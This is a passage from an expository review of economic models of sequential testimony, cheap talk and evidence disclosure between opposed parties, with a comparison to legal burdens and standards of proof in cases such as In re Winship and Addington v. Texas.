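Suppose the correct award is 10 and the plaintiff claims 11. The defendant's best reply is to report about 9.16, and the formula then gives an award of 10. The plaintiff has spent 0.5 on the lie and gained nothing. The reply costs the defendant about 0.35, but truthfully reporting 10 would have been worse, because the arbiter would then have awarded 10.63.

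If the plaintiff exaggerates by only 0.01, the defendant's best reply is to understate by much more, about 0.13. This large response matters because such a small lie carries almost no penalty, so the plaintiff would tell it if it raised the award even slightly.

The defendant does not gain from understating when the plaintiff has told the truth. If the plaintiff truthfully reports 10 and the defendant reports 9.5, the arbiter wrongly concludes that the plaintiff exaggerated and awards about 9.89. The defendant saves 0.11 on the award, but the lie costs 0.125. The margin is narrow, as it is in the courtroom under the light burden, where the defence only breaks even by lying in reply to an honest accusation.

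In both models, the second speaker can cancel the effect of the first speaker's lie but cannot gain by lying in reply to the truth. In Vaccari's model, a single costly report reverses the verdict. In Emons and Fluet's model, the arbiter adjusts the decision more finely, and the adjustment depends on the exact shape of the cost function. Emons and Fluet suspect that most of their results hold for other cost functions, but they prove them only for the one they use.

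Emons and Fluet also acknowledge that truth-telling is not the only equilibrium. The strategies from simultaneous hearings, in which each party distorts the figure by 0.5, remain an equilibrium when the parties take turns. They say it is unclear why the parties should coordinate on telling the truth instead, though they suggest that the lower cost might be a reason.

If the parties do tell the truth, hearing both becomes worthwhile more often. This comparison assumes that the arbiter's prior information is poor enough for him to want testimony. With simultaneous hearings, the fixed cost of testifying must be below 0.25 per party for hearing both parties to cost less than hearing one. With sequential hearings the limit rises to 0.5, because hearing the second party now removes all the lying that a lone party would do. Above that limit, the arbiter does better to hear one party and correct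 for its exaggeration.

In this model a party must testify if the arbiter calls on it. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2020) later considered parties who can choose whether to present evidence. In equilibrium the two parties never both testify. If the evidence strongly favours one side, that side testifies and distorts it, but neither testifies when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected. The threat of a reply can keep the first speaker honest only if the opponent will speak.

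## Must lies be costly, or can free talk or checkable evidence do the work?

In Vaccari's courtroom, the defence can answer a false accusation because the answer costs less when the client is innocent. If lying were free, a defence lawyer who had a winning reply would make it for every client, so the verdict would depend only on what the prosecutor had said. The prosecutor would then make the same accusation against every defendant, choosing one that no reply could overturn if there was one, so the guilty and the innocent would get the same verdict.

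Free talk fails in this case because the two lawyers agree about nothing. Two experts advising on the size of a budget usually disagree less. Both may want a bigger budget when the need is greater, and disagree only about how much bigger it should be.

### Free talk between experts who partly agree

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study this milder kind of conflict. Two experts know the state and advise a decision maker one after the other, and the decision is a point on a line instead of a choice between two verdicts. One round of advice never reveals every state. But if the experts are biased in opposite directions, it is always better to consult both than only one, and a chance for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. (With experts biased in the same direction, consulting the second never helps.)

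An example with the usual assumptions of this literature shows how these results arise. The state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver wants her decision to match it. The "low" expert's ideal decision is 0.1 below the state, the "high" expert's is 0.1 above it, and each wants the decision to be as close as possible to their ideal. The receiver's loss is the square of her error, so when she is unsure of the state she chooses its average value.

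If she hears only the high expert, she can't take his figures at face value, because he would add 0.1 to all of them. He can credibly tell her only whether the state is above or below 0.3. She then chooses 0.65 or 0.15, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the state is exactly 0.3, his ideal is 0.4, halfway between her two choices, so he has no reason to misreport which side of 0.3 the state is on, though he would have one if the division were finer.

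With both experts, the receiver can do much better. The low expert names a figure, and the high expert either accepts it or objects by naming one at least 0.2 higher. The receiver adopts the last figure named. If the state is 0.5 and the low expert says so, the high expert, whose ideal is 0.6, gains nothing by objecting. Accepting leaves the decision 0.1 too low for him, and objecting would make it at least 0.1 too high. If the low expert says 0.45 instead, the high expert can object with 0.65, which is only 0.05 from his ideal. The low expert wanted 0.4 and gets 0.65, so he would have done better to tell the truth.

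The scheme works only for states below 0.8, because the high expert can't object to claims above that. To answer a claim of 0.93, for example, the high expert would have to name at least 1.13, and the state can't be higher than 1. When the state is above 0.8, the low expert says only that it is at least 0.8, and the receiver chooses 0.9. She still learns the exact state four times out of five, and her average squared error falls from about 0.031 with one expert to about 0.0007 with two.

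No other rule for a single round could close the gap. If every state were revealed, the high expert could have no reply to the low expert's message for 0.93 that raised the decision above 0.93, because he would prefer anything up to 1.13 and would use that reply. So when the state is 0.95, the low expert can send the message for 0.93 and the high expert can't correct it. The low expert gains from this, so he will not reveal 0.95.

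A rebuttal solves this problem by letting the experts swap roles. In the example, the low expert opens by naming a figure below 0.5 or saying the state is 0.5 or more. If he names a figure, the high expert can object as before, because there is always enough room above it for his objection. If he says 0.5 or more, the high expert names the figure, and the low expert can rebut it with one at least 0.2 lower. When the state is 0.95 and the high expert claims 1, the low expert replies with 0.8, and the high expert ends up worse off than if he had told the truth.

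The scheme needs one more rule, because the low expert could falsely say "0.5 or more" to get the last word. The high expert may therefore answer with a figure of 0.5 or less, which the receiver accepts without hearing a rebuttal. If the state is 0.3, the high expert names 0.4, his own ideal, and the low expert regrets the lie. With these rules the receiver always learns the state, for any two opposed biases whose sizes add up to no more than half the length of the scale.

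These schemes have two weaknesses. The first is that the receiver believes the figure an objecting expert names, although it will often be 0.1 above the truth. The definition of equilibrium allows this belief because it is off-path. The second weakness is that babbling is also always an equilibrium when talk is free.

### Asking each expert a different question

A 1999 draft of Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* shows that experts who report simultaneously can also reveal everything on a single scale, as long as their biases add up to no more than half its length. This is the same condition as in the rebuttal example. When two reports conflict, the receiver can choose a decision so extreme that whichever expert lied is worse off for having lied. Vaccari's judge can't do this because there are only two verdicts to choose from.

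Battaglini does not think these equilibria are plausible, and they fail a test like the one Vaccari took from him. If each expert has a small chance of misjudging the state, no truthful equilibrium survives on a single scale, however long.

The result is very different when a policy involves more than one question, as most do. The published version of Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) proves that two experts can then generally reveal everything, even if their conflict of interest is arbitrarily large. The draft opens with the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives, in which the car industry talked almost entirely about jobs and the supporters of regulation talked about health and the environment.

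In the simplest case, the receiver must get two numbers, x and y, right. One expert agrees with her about x but wants y to be higher, and the other agrees with her about y but wants x to be higher. She asks each expert only about the number they agree with her about. Neither can influence the number they want to change, so neither gains by lying.

The experts don't need to agree with her completely about either number. Suppose that an expert would like the decision to be 2 higher on x and 1 higher on y. The receiver can arrange the questions so that this expert's answer only moves the decision along a line on which y falls by 2 whenever x rises by 1. If he moves it t steps along this line, the square of his distance from his ideal is

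(2 − t)² + (1 + 2t)² = 5 + 5t².

This is smallest when t is 0, so he does best by telling the truth. The other expert's answer fixes the position of the line. The receiver asks each expert about the direction at right angles to his bias, because small moves in that direction neither help nor hurt that expert.

The method fails if the experts' biases lie along the same line, as they do when the experts want exactly opposite things. It therefore fails for a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who care only about the verdict, however many facts are in dispute.

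Where the equilibrium does apply, the experts' answers can't contradict each other, so the receiver doesn't need special beliefs about conflicting reports, and occasional mistakes by the experts do no harm. With the squared losses used here, the experts can't gain by colluding. The equilibrium holds when they report simultaneously, and Battaglini's draft gives an extra condition under which it also holds when they report in turn. But the receiver must know the direction of each expert's bias to choose the questions. Battaglini also assumes that every combination of x and y is possible. Otherwise the two answers could together describe a state that can't exist, and the receiver would again have to decide who had lied.

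### Evidence that the receiver can check

Lawyers who disagree about everything can still inform a judge if they can prove what they say. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts made an early formal case for this kind of competition in 1986. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) place their paper, *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, among those in which senders have the same information and choose what to disclose.

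In the simplest case, both lawyers hold all the documents and can't forge any. Any document that would change the verdict helps one of them, and that lawyer will produce it. The judge doesn't have to wonder what a silent lawyer is hiding, as she would if she heard only one side. The order of speaking doesn't matter either, because each lawyer would produce the same documents without hearing the other.

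People can often prove only part of what they know. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, find that surprisingly little proof is enough if the speakers have conflicting preferences. Their rule for the listener is to believe a claim unless somebody refutes it.

Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, illustrates the rule with a judge who must set damages at a whole number between 1 and 1,000. The plaintiff wants a high award and has no evidence. The defendant wants a low award and can disprove any wrong figure, but he can't prove the correct one. The plaintiff speaks first and names an amount. The judge awards that amount unless the defendant refutes it, in which case she awards 1.

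If the correct amount is 400 and the plaintiff claims 400, the defendant cannot refute it, and she gets 400. If she claims 401 or 900, the defendant proves it wrong, and she gets 1. She therefore tells the truth, and the judge learns the exact amount from a party who has no evidence and wants a larger award.

Without the plaintiff's claim, the defendant's evidence is nearly useless. If the judge heard two messages from the defendant instead, she still couldn't tell at least 998 amounts apart. Lipman notes that even 500 messages from the defendant would be less useful to her than one unsupported claim followed by one reply. Free talk becomes informative here because the defendant can aim his evidence at the figure the plaintiff claimed. He must hear the claim before he answers, since otherwise he would have to guess which of the 999 wrong figures to disprove.

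But the rule punishes honest mistakes harshly. A plaintiff who miscounts and claims 401 loses almost the whole award, much as a prosecutor under Vaccari's light burden can lose a sound case because of an honest misreading.

Lipman and Seppi add a requirement of proof for claims that couldn't be refuted even if they were false. Suppose a company and an informant both know the company's profits. The company wants the tax office to believe profits were low, and the informant wants it to believe they were high. The accounts can prove that the company earned at least a certain amount, but nothing can prove that it isn't hiding more. If profits were 3 million, no document could refute a claim of 4 million. The tax office therefore accepts a figure only if whoever claims it shows records for that amount.

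If the company now claims 2 million and shows records for it, the informant can claim 3 million and show records for that. Nobody can produce records for 4 million, and the company can't refute the truth, so the claim of 3 million stands. The same method works with more than two speakers and in many orders, as long as everyone gets a turn.

Lipman shows that when the receiver uses this rule, every equilibrium leads her to the truth. If the debate ended in a false conclusion, at least one speaker would have preferred the true one. That speaker could have used their turn to refute the standing claim and replace it with the true one, which nobody could then have refuted. This guarantee is stronger than Vaccari's, which covers only one of the possible equilibria.

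The receiver only needs to know that, for any two conclusions she might reach, one speaker prefers the first and another prefers the second. She doesn't need to know which speaker prefers which. Also, whenever a false claim can be refuted but hasn't been yet, a speaker must be able to find a single piece of evidence that both refutes it and supports the truth. Lipman argues that this evidence requirement is weak because it holds in several standard models of evidence.

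### Why the best reply depends on the argument it answers

Sometimes there isn't enough time for either side to present a full case. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein modelled this problem in 2001, and Lipman summarises their model. Five points bear on a dispute, and each favours either the plaintiff or the defendant. The side with more points in its favour should win. Each lawyer can prove points that favour their own side, but in the version below has time to prove only one.

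The judge does better to treat the plaintiff's point as shorthand for a longer claim than to count the points she hears, since the count would always be one each. For example, if the plaintiff proves A, the judge can take this to mean that A, B and at least one other point favour the plaintiff. The defendant refutes that claim by proving that B favours the defendant. The rule below applies this idea to all five points.

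| Plaintiff proves | What the judge takes it to claim | Defendant wins by proving |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B and at least one other | B |
| B | B, C and E | C or E |
| C | C, D and at least one other | D |
| D | B, D and E | B or E |
| E | A, D and E | A or D |

Under this rule, proving D defeats a plaintiff who relied on C or E, but not one who relied on A or B. The reply is meant to test what the plaintiff implied, and a plaintiff who proves A has implied nothing in particular about D. Observers who overlook this might think it irrational to treat the same fact so differently.

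The five points can fall in 32 ways, and the judge gets only three of them wrong. A plaintiff with exactly A, C and E in their favour should win but loses, while a plaintiff with only A and B, or only C and D, should lose but wins. Glazer and Rubinstein showed that no rule of this kind can do better. The remaining errors arise because the plaintiff has only five points with which to refer to ten possible sets of three.

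If the plaintiff could also make claims without proof, the errors would disappear. The plaintiff would list the points in their favour, and the defendant would win by disproving any one of them. As in the damages case, the judge does best when one side makes claims freely and the other replies with checkable evidence.

### When honest evidence is expensive

The discussion so far has assumed that producing evidence costs nothing. Kartik and colleagues show that if it does have a cost, adding a second sender can leave the receiver worse off, even if the two senders oppose each other. In their model, senders can withhold evidence but can't lie. Each sender may be uninformed, and each wants to move the receiver's belief in a particular direction.

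A trial with simple numbers shows how this can happen. A defendant is equally likely to be innocent or guilty. The defence knows which, and can prove innocence when it is true, at a cost of 0.3. Its payoff is the judge's final probability of innocence, minus any cost. If the defendant is innocent, proving it yields 0.7, while silence yields at most 0.5, because silence can't make the judge more confident of innocence than she was at the start. The defence therefore always proves innocence when it can, so the judge is always right to infer guilt from silence.

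Suppose there is also a prosecutor, who has an 80% chance of holding proof of guilt when the defendant is guilty and who also pays 0.3 to present it. The prosecutor always presents proof when he has it, and the defence never presents anything. If the judge hears nothing from either side, the defendant is either innocent (50% of all cases) or guilty with no proof available (10%), so she puts the probability of innocence at five in six, or about 0.83. An innocent client's lawyer gets 0.83 from silence and only 0.7 from proving the case, so silence is better. The prosecutor does better by presenting his proof, because silence would leave the judge thinking the defendant is probably innocent.

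This is an equilibrium, and in it the judge acquits a guilty defendant in 10% of all trials, whereas she made no mistakes when she heard only the defence. A less well-informed prosecutor, with a 30% chance of holding proof, would do no damage, because silence from both sides would leave the judge only 59% sure of innocence and the defence would go back to proving it. Even at 80% the harm isn't inevitable, because in another equilibrium the defence keeps proving innocence and the prosecutor never needs to speak.

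The general mechanism comes from a result in Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. If two people disagree about how likely something is, each expects new evidence to bring the other's opinion closer to their own, on average. They expect a bigger shift from more informative evidence.

A sender who must pay to disclose evidence does so only if silence would leave the receiver much too pessimistic. When a second informed sender joins, the first expects that sender's evidence to correct some of this pessimism for free, so paying is less worthwhile and the first sender discloses less. This holds whichever way the second sender is biased, because the expected correction depends on how informative the second sender's behaviour is. Even an opponent's silence can help the first sender's case, as it helps the defence in the example.

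The effect reverses if senders must pay to hide evidence. Kartik and colleagues mention Honda's $70 million fine in 2015 for not reporting death and injury claims. A sender pays to hide bad news because silence leaves the receiver too optimistic. If the sender expects another informed sender to correct that optimism, hiding is less worthwhile, so both senders disclose more. In this case the receiver always benefits from an extra sender.

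Whether an opponent helps therefore depends partly on which behaviour is costly. In Vaccari's model of a courtroom, only lies are costly. In a real trial, lawyers have to search files and pay for experts even to tell the truth. Kartik and colleagues think their result qualifies the case for adversarial procedures, which rests partly on the idea that competition brings out information.

### Replies that blur the evidence

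In all these models, a reply can disprove a false claim or add a missing fact, but can't make good evidence look worse. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, study what happens if it can. An accuser and a respondent compete for public support. Before anyone knows the truth, each chooses how to inform the public. In a constructive debate, the second speaker can only add to the information the first has revealed, while in a toxic debate the second speaker can only obscure it, for example by discrediting a source.

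If the contest is zero-sum, so that one side's gain is the other's loss, constructive debates reveal the state completely and toxic debates reveal nothing. In a constructive debate, either side can reveal the whole truth by itself, so if one side would do better with partial information than with full information, the other would do worse and will reveal the rest. In a toxic debate, either side can destroy all the information by itself, so whichever side expects to lose from something the public might learn will destroy that information. These results don't depend on which side the public favoured at the start.

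In other kinds of contest, the outcome can be less extreme, but a toxic debate never leaves the audience better informed than a constructive one. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also find that toxic debates reveal nothing if the less popular party always gains more from extra support than the more popular party loses. This result also depends on assumptions about voters' views and the parties' attitudes to risk. They associate the condition with democracies, which is an interpretation of the mathematics.

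Lawyers usually know the facts before they decide what to say, so the model doesn't describe a trial directly. But it helps us identify an assumption behind the rule of believing a claim unless somebody refutes it. The plaintiff in the damages case tells the truth because the defendant can't refute a true figure. If he could make a true figure look as doubtful as a false one, telling the truth would no longer protect her award.

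The table compares the different regimes when the senders are opposed.

| Regime | What disciplines the first speaker | Does order matter? | Is the truth fully revealed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly talk, two possible decisions (Vaccari) | The opponent can afford to answer a lie | Yes, simultaneous senders can't both be truthful | Yes, in one equilibrium |
| Free talk, two possible decisions, no shared interests | Nothing | No | No |
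| Free talk on one scale, one round (Krishna and Morgan) | The other expert can object | Yes, the objector must hear the claim | No, but two opposed experts do better than one |
| Free talk on one scale, with rebuttal (Krishna and Morgan) | Each expert can answer the other | Yes | It can be |
| Free talk on several questions (Battaglini) | Each expert answers only where a lie brings no gain | No, though speaking in turn needs an extra condition | Yes, unless the biases lie along one line |
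| Both sides hold all the evidence, at no cost | The opponent will produce whatever is left out | No | Yes |
| Limited evidence (Lipman and Seppi) | Somebody can refute a false claim | Many orders work, but a reply must follow the claim it refutes | Yes, if the right evidence exists |
| One provable point each (Glazer and Rubinstein) | The reply tests what the first point implied | Yes | No, three errors in 32 cases |
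| Evidence that is costly to disclose (Kartik and colleagues) | The receiver is suspicious of silence | The senders report simultaneously | No, and an extra sender can make things worse |
| Replies that add information, zero-sum (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk) | The opponent can reveal the rest | Either side can go first | Yes |
| Replies that blur information, zero-sum (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk) | Nothing, since the opponent can blur the truth too | Either side can go first | No, nothing is revealed |

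## How does the second speaker's burden compare with legal standards of proof?

Vaccari writes that the second speaker has to prove its case "beyond a reasonable doubt." He compares this to a trial in which the court presumes that one party is right until the other persuades it otherwise. The burdens are similar, but the legal phrase describes how sure a judge must be, while Vaccari's burden requires a report that the speaker would be worse off making if it were false.

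### What lawyers mean by a burden of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two separate duties, which George Mason University's *Economics of Evidence and Proof* defines. The burden of production determines which party must produce evidence on a disputed fact. The burden of persuasion is how certain the judge or jury must be before reaching a decision. Kaplow explains in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that a party loses by default if it fails to meet the burden of production. It can still lose after meeting that burden, because its evidence may not be persuasive.

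American courts use three main standards for the burden of persuasion. The lowest, preponderance of the evidence, applies in most civil disputes and requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. The highest, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, applies in criminal trials. Clear and convincing evidence lies between the two.

The standard of proof decided the outcome of the U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970). A New York family court judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, and sent him to a training school where he could have been held for six years. The judge admitted that the proof might not meet the criminal standard, but relied on a state law that required only a preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that the Constitution requires the government to prove beyond a reasonable doubt every fact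 that makes up a crime, for children as well as adults.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court chose the middle standard. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a mental hospital. He accepted that he was ill but denied that there was a substantial basis for thinking him dangerous. The Court considered a preponderance too weak a standard for taking away somebody's liberty. But it doubted that the state could ever prove this kind of claim beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain. The criminal standard might therefore have kept people from getting treatment they needed.

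The Court described the standards as ways of dividing the risk of error. Under the preponderance standard, the two sides share the risk roughly equally, while in a criminal trial society bears almost all of it. The Court also admitted that there were no directly relevant studies of how well jurors understood the differences between the standards.

### Turning a standard into a probability

In a separate opinion in Winship, Justice Harlan explained why the standards differ. A judge or jury can never know for certain what happened, so some verdicts will be wrong whatever the standard. A stricter standard leads to fewer convictions of innocent people and more acquittals of guilty ones. The right standard therefore depends on how bad each mistake is, and Harlan thought it "far worse" to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

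Harlan cited a 1968 article by John Kaplan that applied decision theory to the problem. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give Kaplan's formula. Let P be the probability that the defendant is guilty, A the cost of acquitting a guilty person, and C the cost of convicting an innocent one. An acquittal then has an expected cost of P × A, and a conviction has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C. The judge should convict when the first is larger, which means when

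P > 1 / (1 + A/C).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is the preponderance standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A judge who insisted on 0.99 would have to think a wrongful conviction is 99 times worse.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two kinds of mistake. Kaplow uses this point against the common argument that criminal trials need a stricter standard because the stakes are high. High stakes make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions, and doubling both harms doesn't change the threshold. Justifying a stricter standard requires arguing, as Harlan did, that a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal.

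With a threshold of 0.91, one in eleven of the people convicted on evidence that only just meets it would be innocent. The overall number of mistakes of each kind depends on how strong the evidence usually is, so we can't calculate it from the formula alone.

Courts do not put numbers on reasonable doubt. Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who said that nobody had found a way to measure how strongly a person believes something. Tribe concluded in *Trial by Mathematics* that courts should not generally use mathematical methods, even if they could make trials much more accurate, because they would conflict too sharply with other important values. But the formula still helps with the comparison here, because it separates the probability of guilt from the relative seriousness of the two mistakes, and a legal standard depends on both.

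### A report that would not pay if it were false

Vaccari's burden depends on neither of these. Under the strict burden, the defence needs a report of at least 1. No lawyer with a guilty client would find such a report worth making, so a judge who hears one can be certain that the client is innocent.

The strict burden is a higher standard than reasonable doubt. In Addington, the Court remarked that to guarantee error-free convictions, the state would have to prove guilt "beyond all doubt." It described the reasonable-doubt standard as a compromise between protecting the individual and what can be proved. The strict burden makes no such compromise. A real court that demanded certainty would reject many true claims for lack of evidence, but in Vaccari's model the lawyer of an innocent client can always make the required report for no more than an acquittal is worth.

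The verdict also doesn't depend on how the judge weighs a wrongful conviction against a wrongful acquittal. Suppose she thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts only if the probability of guilt is above about 0.91. Vaccari's assumptions allow for this, and his result is unchanged. In the truthful equilibrium, both lawyers truthfully report whether the defendant is guilty, so the probability of guilt is either 0 or 1 once she has heard them. She would reach the same verdict with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.99.

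Vaccari's burden depends instead on what the second speaker stands to gain and what lying would cost it, so it can move in the opposite direction from a legal standard. If a heavier sentence makes an acquittal worth 2 to the defence instead of 1, the lawyer of a guilty client will tell any lie that costs less than 2, and the strict burden rises from 1 to 2. In Winship, the Court gave the defendant's large stake as a reason for making convictions harder to obtain. In Vaccari's model, the same stake makes it harder for the defence to overturn an accusation, because a defendant with more to lose has more reason to lie.

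From a criminal lawyer's point of view, the burden also falls on the wrong party. When the prosecutor speaks first, the defence has to prove innocence, whereas Winship requires the government to prove guilt. Letting the defence open would move the burden to the prosecutor, which is closer to the presumption of innocence. But the size of that burden would depend on how much the prosecutor wants a conviction and how much the prosecutor stands to lose by lying, not on the defendant's liberty.

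In a criminal trial, the prosecution presents its case first and bears the burden of persuasion. The law can therefore assign the burden regardless of who speaks first, while in Vaccari's model the second speaker bears it.

The second speaker's burden combines features of the legal burdens of production and persuasion. Like a burden of production, it arises at a particular point in the proceedings, and a party that doesn't meet it loses by default. But meeting a burden of production only lets a party's case continue, while a second speaker who meets Vaccari's burden wins.

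### Proving a case or discrediting the other side's

Trial lawyers distinguish between proving their own case and impeaching the other side's, which means giving the court reasons not to believe it. For example, an alibi can prove a defendant innocent, whereas showing that the main witness lied only weakens the case against the defendant.

The strict burden (φ = 0) corresponds roughly to proving a case, and the light burden (φ equal to the first report) to impeachment. Vaccari describes both as requiring "undeniable evidence," but the strict burden requires evidence of innocence, while the light burden requires only evidence that the prosecutor lied.

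The light burden resembles the defence's position in a criminal trial, where a defendant can win by raising enough doubt about the prosecution's case. But if a witness in a real trial is shown to have exaggerated, the jury still has to consider whether the rest of the evidence proves guilt. Under the light burden, the judge acquits as soon as the defence exposes a false report.

If prosecutors sometimes misreport by mistake or out of habit, whether the judge should apply the light burden depends on the legal standard. Suppose the prosecutor reports −0.4 and the defence replies with 0.6, just enough to win under the light burden. The reply shows that the state is higher than −0.4, but the defendant could still be guilty. Suppose that, in the judge's experience, seven out of ten such defendants are guilty. A judge with a threshold of 0.91 would acquit, as the light burden requires, but a judge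 with a threshold of 0.5 would want to find against the defendant and so wouldn't be willing to apply that burden.

The conclusion is different if the defence speaks first. Under the light burden, the prosecutor could then win a conviction by showing that the defence had exaggerated. But innocent people's lawyers might exaggerate too. If only seven in ten of the defendants in this position were guilty, a judge with a threshold of 0.91 would refuse to convict and would want the prosecutor to meet the strict burden. Vaccari doesn't connect his burdens with the harm done by wrong verdicts in this way, but his model and Kaplan's formula together suggest that criminal courts should do roughly what they already do, which is to accept impeachment from the defence but require proof from the prosecution.

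### When the judge has to think in probabilities again

A report of 1 proves innocence only if the judge knows what an acquittal is worth to the defence. If she knows she might be underestimating that value, the report becomes evidence she has to weigh.

The figures here are a new calculation based on Vaccari's courtroom, and he does not consider this case. Suppose that an acquittal is worth 2 to the defence in one trial in five and 1 in the rest, and that the judge can't tell which kind of trial she is hearing. For simplicity, let the state be −0.3 for every guilty defendant and 0.3 for every innocent one. The prosecutor has made an accusation, and the judge applies the strict burden of 1.

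The lawyer of an innocent client always makes the report, because it costs 0.7 and an acquittal is worth at least 1. The same report costs 1.3 for a guilty client, so the lawyer makes it when an acquittal is worth 2, for a net gain of 0.7, but not when it is worth 1. One guilty defendant in five therefore meets the burden.

A lawyer with an innocent client is now five times as likely to make the report as a lawyer with a guilty one. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, which Kaplow (2024) describes as the strength with which information supports one hypothesis over another. To reach a verdict from this ratio, the judge also needs to know what share of defendants are guilty.

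| Share of accused defendants who are guilty | Probability of guilt after the defence reports 1 | Verdict with a threshold of 0.5 | Verdict with a threshold of 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | Acquit | Acquit |
| 90% | 0.64 | Convict | Acquit |
| 99% | 0.95 | Convict | Convict |

In the middle row, the verdict depends on how the judge weighs the two mistakes, as it does in law. In the bottom row, even a cautious judge would convict a defendant who had met the burden. The table assumes a fixed share of guilty defendants, but in a full analysis that share would depend on when prosecutors chose to make false accusations.

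The judge could restore certainty by raising the burden to 2. A report of 2 would cost the lawyer of a guilty client 2.3, which is more than any acquittal is worth. But it would cost the lawyer of an innocent client 1.7, and in four trials out of five an acquittal is worth only 1. In those trials the defence would lose more by answering a false accusation than it would gain, so a prosecutor who knew this could convict innocent people by lying. The judge will make some mistakes with any burden, so she has to decide which kind is worse.

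### Who should carry the burden?

In the truthful equilibrium, it doesn't matter which party carries the burden. But if the judge is unsure about the parties' stakes, Vaccari's model gives her a reason to have the party she understands better speak second and carry the burden, because only the second speaker's stake and lying costs matter to her. In a criminal court, that might well be the prosecutor, if prosecutors face similar rewards and penalties from case to case while defendants differ widely in how much they have to lose. The legal rule also puts the burden on the prosecutor, but for a different reason.

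Economists who study legal procedure have given several other answers. In the title of a 1985 chapter on the disclosure of evidence, Joel Sobel asked who should bear the burden of proof. Kaplow lists the chapter among studies of the burden of production, many of which focus on the parties' incentives to present evidence and the cost of deciding cases.

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, look for the assignment of the burden of proof that makes litigation cheapest. They find that a well-assigned burden reduces how much information the parties have to send to the court. As an invented example, suppose both parties hold a document that settles the dispute, it costs $1,000 to present, and it favours the defendant nine times out of ten. If the plaintiff has the burden, she presents the document only when it favours her, and the court correctly infers from her silence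 that it favours the defendant. This costs an average of $100 per dispute, compared with $900 if the defendant has the burden, and the court is equally accurate either way.

As in Vaccari's model, the court learns something when a party doesn't meet its burden. But Hay and Spier's parties sometimes have to produce the evidence, whereas the second speaker in Vaccari's truthful equilibrium never has to make the costly reply. Hay's *Allocating the Burden of Proof* (1997) adds the decision to sue, the possibility of a settlement, and parties who are unsure whether a claim has merit, all of which he argues are critical to understanding how a burden of proof should work.

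Shin compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures, which bears on the prior question of whether the parties should supply the evidence at all. He concluded that they should, but Vaccari showed that this conclusion can change if the parties can falsify the evidence.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, instead treats litigation as a way of influencing how people behave before they get to court. He finds that when a dispute is about what one party did, putting the burden on the other party affects incentives most. In a trial about the defendant's conduct, the burden would therefore fall on the accuser, and in Vaccari's model the defence would then speak first.

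Kaplow asks how strong the evidence should have to be, rather than who should produce it. His answer depends on two effects of a lower threshold for liability. It deters more harmful acts, because people who commit them expect to pay more often. It also discourages, or "chills," more harmless acts, because people who do nothing wrong are more likely to be found liable by mistake.

Suppose the fine is $1,000 and one in ten people who act comes before a court. Under a strict threshold, the court fines 60% of those whose act was harmful and 10% of those whose act was harmless, so the expected fine is $60 for a harmful act and $10 for a harmless one. Under a looser threshold, the percentages are 80% and 20%, and the expected fines rise to $80 and $20. The change deters people who would have gained between $60 and $80 from a harmful act, and chills people who would have gained between $10 and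 $20 from a harmless one. On Kaplow's approach, the change is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the total gains that both groups give up.

This comparison has little to do with whether a particular defendant is probably guilty. Kaplow argues that the best threshold could be much stricter or much looser than a preponderance, depending on how many acts of each kind the law would discourage. He also shows that a stricter threshold can lead courts to punish more innocent people. If the authorities investigate only after harm occurs, a stricter threshold weakens deterrence, which leads to more harmful acts, more investigations and more opportunities to blame the wrong person. He concedes that the information needed to set the best threshold is hard to obtain.

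If courts worked like Vaccari's truthful equilibrium, they would never make mistakes, and Kaplow's trade-off would disappear. People who did nothing wrong would have no reason to fear a false verdict, and every harmful act that came to court would lead to liability. Lawmakers would still have to decide how large the fine should be and how hard to look for offenders. The trade-off remains whenever verdicts can be wrong, for example because the judge is unsure of the second speaker's stake.

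### Do adversarial trials waste money on misleading evidence?

Vaccari presents his result as a reply to the economist Gordon Tullock, who criticised adversarial trials in 1975 and 1980. According to Vaccari, Tullock objected that these trials are expensive because the parties spend money on unnecessary, misleading evidence. This spending is a loss to society even if the court sees through the evidence and reaches the right verdict.

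Vaccari replies that when opposed parties speak in turn, their conflict can prevent the waste that Tullock blamed on it, because neither side spends anything on misleading the court in the truthful equilibrium.

This shows that adversarial procedure need not be wasteful. Actual trials may still be wasteful, because the same protocol also has an equilibrium in which the defence must report 1 to win any close case. If all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the defence of an innocent client in that range spends an average of 0.5 on exaggeration, half the value of an acquittal. Tullock's criticism would be correct for a court in that equilibrium. The reply also covers only the cost of misleading evidence, not what honest parties pay to present their case.

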